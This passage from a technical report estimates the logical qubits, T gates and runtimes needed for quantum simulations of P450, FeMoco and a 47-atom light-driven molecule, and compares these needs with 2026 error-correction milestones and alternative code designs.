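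A better starting state can also shorten each run. If nearly all of the state is the ground state, a single rotation dominates the measured signal, and a chemist can find its angle with shorter circuits. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) gives estimates for three levels of infidelity, the share of the starting state that is not the ground state. For the smaller model of FeMoco, the iron–molybdenum cluster, reducing the infidelity from 10% to 1% makes the calculation about 30 times shorter. This reduction is much larger than the one the agents found for P450, although such a good starting state may be hard to find for a molecule with many competing states.

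The problem for the 47-atom molecule is readout, because estimating a 30% yield to within one percentage point takes about 2,100 runs. If each run covered 100 femtoseconds, they would take more than 4,000 years on one machine, even at the faster superconducting rate. Amplitude estimation would replace the separate runs with one long circuit that evolves the molecule forwards and backwards about 290 times. This would cut the total time by a factor of less than four, but it would require far better error correction.

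A more modest calculation, 84 runs of ten femtoseconds each, would take one machine about 17 years, or 17 machines about a year. Ten femtoseconds is about the time a proton takes to vibrate once, and 84 runs are enough to estimate the yield to within five percentage points. The 8.22-fold reduction in computation per simulated femtosecond is real progress, but a useful simulation of this molecule would need a further reduction of at least a hundredfold.

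### What machines could do in late 2026

No existing machine is close to being able to run either circuit. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* describes two landmarks in storing a single logical qubit. In 2024, Google built one from 101 physical qubits. In October 2026, the trapped-ion company Quantinuum announced one made from 73, which failed in about 1 in 200,000 rounds of error checks. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, calls this failure rate a record low and says it suggests that error-corrected machines may need far fewer physical qubits than people had thought.

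The Quantinuum experiment only stored information, and its failure rate is far too high for chemistry. If each of the P450 circuit's 333 logical qubits failed that often, with just one round of checks per T gate, a run would have about two million errors. The rate would have to be millions of times lower for the run to have a good chance of finishing correctly.

Experiments that calculate with logical qubits are still short. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an optimization algorithm on 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones. The run used 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The researchers said they hadn't established that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning that no single fault could spoil the result. In the same week, Google researchers reported an experiment on up to 105 physical qubits,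 and the smallest layout for P450 needs about 920 times as many.

Headline counts of logical qubits can mislead because they don't show how long the qubits can keep running. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would take ordinary supercomputers years. Simulating P450 needs five times as many logical qubits, and they must last for hours.

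The type of code matters too. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a distance-2 code. Such a code can detect a single error but can't locate it, so the machine has to discard the run and start again. That works for short circuits, but with 1.3 billion T gates, even one detected error per million gates would leave practically no chance of completing a run.

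Researchers don't yet agree on what should count as a scalable logical qubit. Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed four conditions. In *Scalable Logical Qubits*, Ivezic (2026) tests ten studies against these conditions and compares the conditions with the rules of a $215 million US Department of Energy contest.

Whether a machine on a company's roadmap could run these simulations depends on both how many logical qubits it has and how many T gates it can perform on them before an error gets through. The P450 circuit needs at least 333 logical qubits and 1.3 billion T gates. Simulating one femtosecond of the 47-atom molecule needs 6,033 logical qubits and 100 billion T gates. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits that can perform 100 million gates could run neither, although it has three times as many qubits as P450 needs.

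### Designs that need fewer physical qubits

Better codes could change the number of physical qubits much more than the agents' circuits do. Ivezic (2026), in *Mitten Codes*, describes a family of codes from Caltech and the company Oratomic that stores 195 logical qubits in a block of 975 data qubits, or five per logical qubit. Two blocks could hold all the logical qubits of the P450 circuit, and 31 blocks, with about 30,000 data qubits, could hold those of the 47-atom circuit. The magic-state factories and the qubits that perform the error checks would add to these totals. Codes of this kind generally need connections between distant qubits, which a flat chip with links only between neighbours doesn't have.

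The evidence for mitten codes so far comes from simulations, which had two failures in 15 billion logical operations. At that rate, with one operation per T gate, a P450 run would fail about one time in six, which is tolerable, but a one-femtosecond simulation of the 47-atom molecule would have about 13 failures. Both circuits would need additional operations for their CNOTs, so the real figures would be higher.

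Cat qubits are built to make bit-flip errors extremely rare, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct phase errors. A repetition code of distance d can do this with 2d − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of about 2d². *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that the smaller FeMoco model would take 6,808 physical qubits and 23.6 hours. Low and colleagues estimate that the same model would take about 200,000 superconducting qubits and just under a day. The cat-qubit estimate depends on the hardware suppressing bit flips well enough throughout the run.

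Both estimates use the same compressed Hamiltonian for FeMoco, with the same effective norm, so nearly all of the difference comes from hardware and layout. This 30-fold difference is far larger than the agents' 1.44-fold saving in logical qubits for P450. The two kinds of improvement can multiply, but only if someone designs the circuit and layout together.

### Would the P450 savings carry over to larger molecules?

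Several other molecules that need strongly correlated electrons treated accurately would fit on much the same machines as P450. Low and colleagues give these estimates, again for circuits from before the agents' work:

| Model | Orbitals | Physical qubits, run of about a month | Physical qubits, run of about a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium catalyst | 56 | 80,000 | 145,000 |
| FeMoco, smaller model | 54 | 89,000 | 200,000 |
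| P450 Compound I | 58 | 97,000 | 223,000 |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 100 | 183,000 | 449,000 |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 150 | 294,000 | 1,193,000 |

The larger FeMoco model, with 76 orbitals, needs 167,000 physical qubits for a run of under a month.

The main obstacle to using the agents' P450 method on larger models is that the one-hot register grows with the number of orbital vectors. The number of T gates saved also grows, so whether the savings justify the register depends on its size relative to the angle register it replaces.

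The next table is a rough comparison based on the published sizes of the compressed Hamiltonians. It assumes that each model uses the agents' method, with two vectors per qubit, and that the older method loads the angles in three batches, as it does for P450.

| Model | Orbitals | Vectors to cover | One-hot qubits | Angle-register qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium catalyst | 56 | 168 | 84 | 190 |
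| FeMoco, smaller model | 54 | 297 | 149 | 252 |
| P450 Compound I | 58 | 290 | 145 | 247 |
| FeMoco, larger model | 76 | 893 | 447 | 325 |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 100 | 650 | 325 | 462 |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 150 | 1,083 | 542 | 700 |

By this estimate, the one-hot register is smaller in five of the six models, including the two largest, so the saving doesn't necessarily disappear for larger molecules. The exception is the larger FeMoco model, where the new method would need 122 more qubits than the old one because the compression uses an unusually large number of vectors for the model's 76 orbitals. The new method could still have a lower Q·T for this model, because it would also avoid much larger table lookups. Letting four vectors share a qubit would halve the register again but require more ANDs for each digit.

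The other one-hot register, which identifies the square, could be a bigger problem. For P450 it takes 126 qubits, which fit into workspace the circuit needs anyway. The smaller FeMoco model has 270 squares, so the same design would need 270 qubits at that point in the circuit, far more than the 149 for its vectors. Someone would have to pack this register more tightly too, or return to a table lookup. The agents' best P450 circuit is a good starting point for FeMoco, but copying it unchanged would probably waste qubits.

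The trick for handling spin should transfer easily to other molecules. It saves eight T gates per orbital in every walk step, whatever the molecule, though this was a small part of the saving for P450.

A 500-orbital model of Compound I would still be hard to simulate. In the estimates for the ruthenium catalyst, the number of physical qubits needed for a day-long run grows slightly faster than the square of the number of orbitals. If P450 followed the same trend, 500 orbitals would need about 100 times as many physical qubits as 58, or more than 20 million. This is a long extrapolation, and nobody has published a compressed Hamiltonian of this type for such a large P450 model. The agents' saving would offset only the extra qubits needed for about 50% more orbitals.

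### Which light-driven reactions are within reach?

The changes to the 47-atom circuit should transfer to other molecules more easily than those for P450, because they depend little on the molecule. The table for 1/r depends on the grid, so any molecule on the same grid can use it. Every nucleus has a whole-number charge, so dividing branches among the nuclei works for any molecule. Copying coordinates instead of swapping them saves about the same share of the T gates for each particle, and it matters more as the molecule grows.

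For large molecules, the number of T gates grows roughly with the cube of the number of particles. Doubling the particles gives about four times as many pairs, which roughly quadruples the norm and the number of walk steps, and each step has to go through twice as many coordinates. A molecule with half as many particles as C₂₃H₂₀N₃O would therefore need about an eighth as many T gates, and simulating a femtosecond would take less than a day.

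The reaction of ammonia with boron trifluoride, one of the smaller tests in the original paper by Pocrnic's team, involves 8 nuclei and 42 electrons. The circuit would have the same form as for a light-driven reaction, although this reaction isn't one. Scaling the agents' circuit to these 50 particles, with the same box and grid, gives about 1,600 logical qubits and 260,000 walk steps per femtosecond, each using 10,000 T gates. The total of 2.6 × 10⁹ T gates per femtosecond is just inside the medium-term range. At 25 microseconds per Toffoli, simulating one femtosecond would take 4.5 hours, and 100 femtoseconds about 19 days.

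Small molecules like this one are the most likely first targets for simulating nuclei and electrons together. But classical methods also have their best chance with small molecules, since eight atoms have only 18 independent vibrations. Even here, simulating 100 femtoseconds would take 2.6 × 10¹¹ T gates in a single run, which needs an application-scale machine.

Replacing the innermost electrons with pseudopotentials could bring larger molecules closer to being simulated. Each carbon atom has two such electrons, so doing this for carbon alone would remove 46 of the 234 particles in the 47-atom molecule. By the cubic rule, that would roughly halve the number of T gates, and a coarser grid could reduce it further. The agents' method for 1/r should adapt to the simplest kind of pseudopotential, because its polynomials can approximate any smooth function of distance. More accurate kinds depend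 on each electron's angular momentum and would need new circuits.
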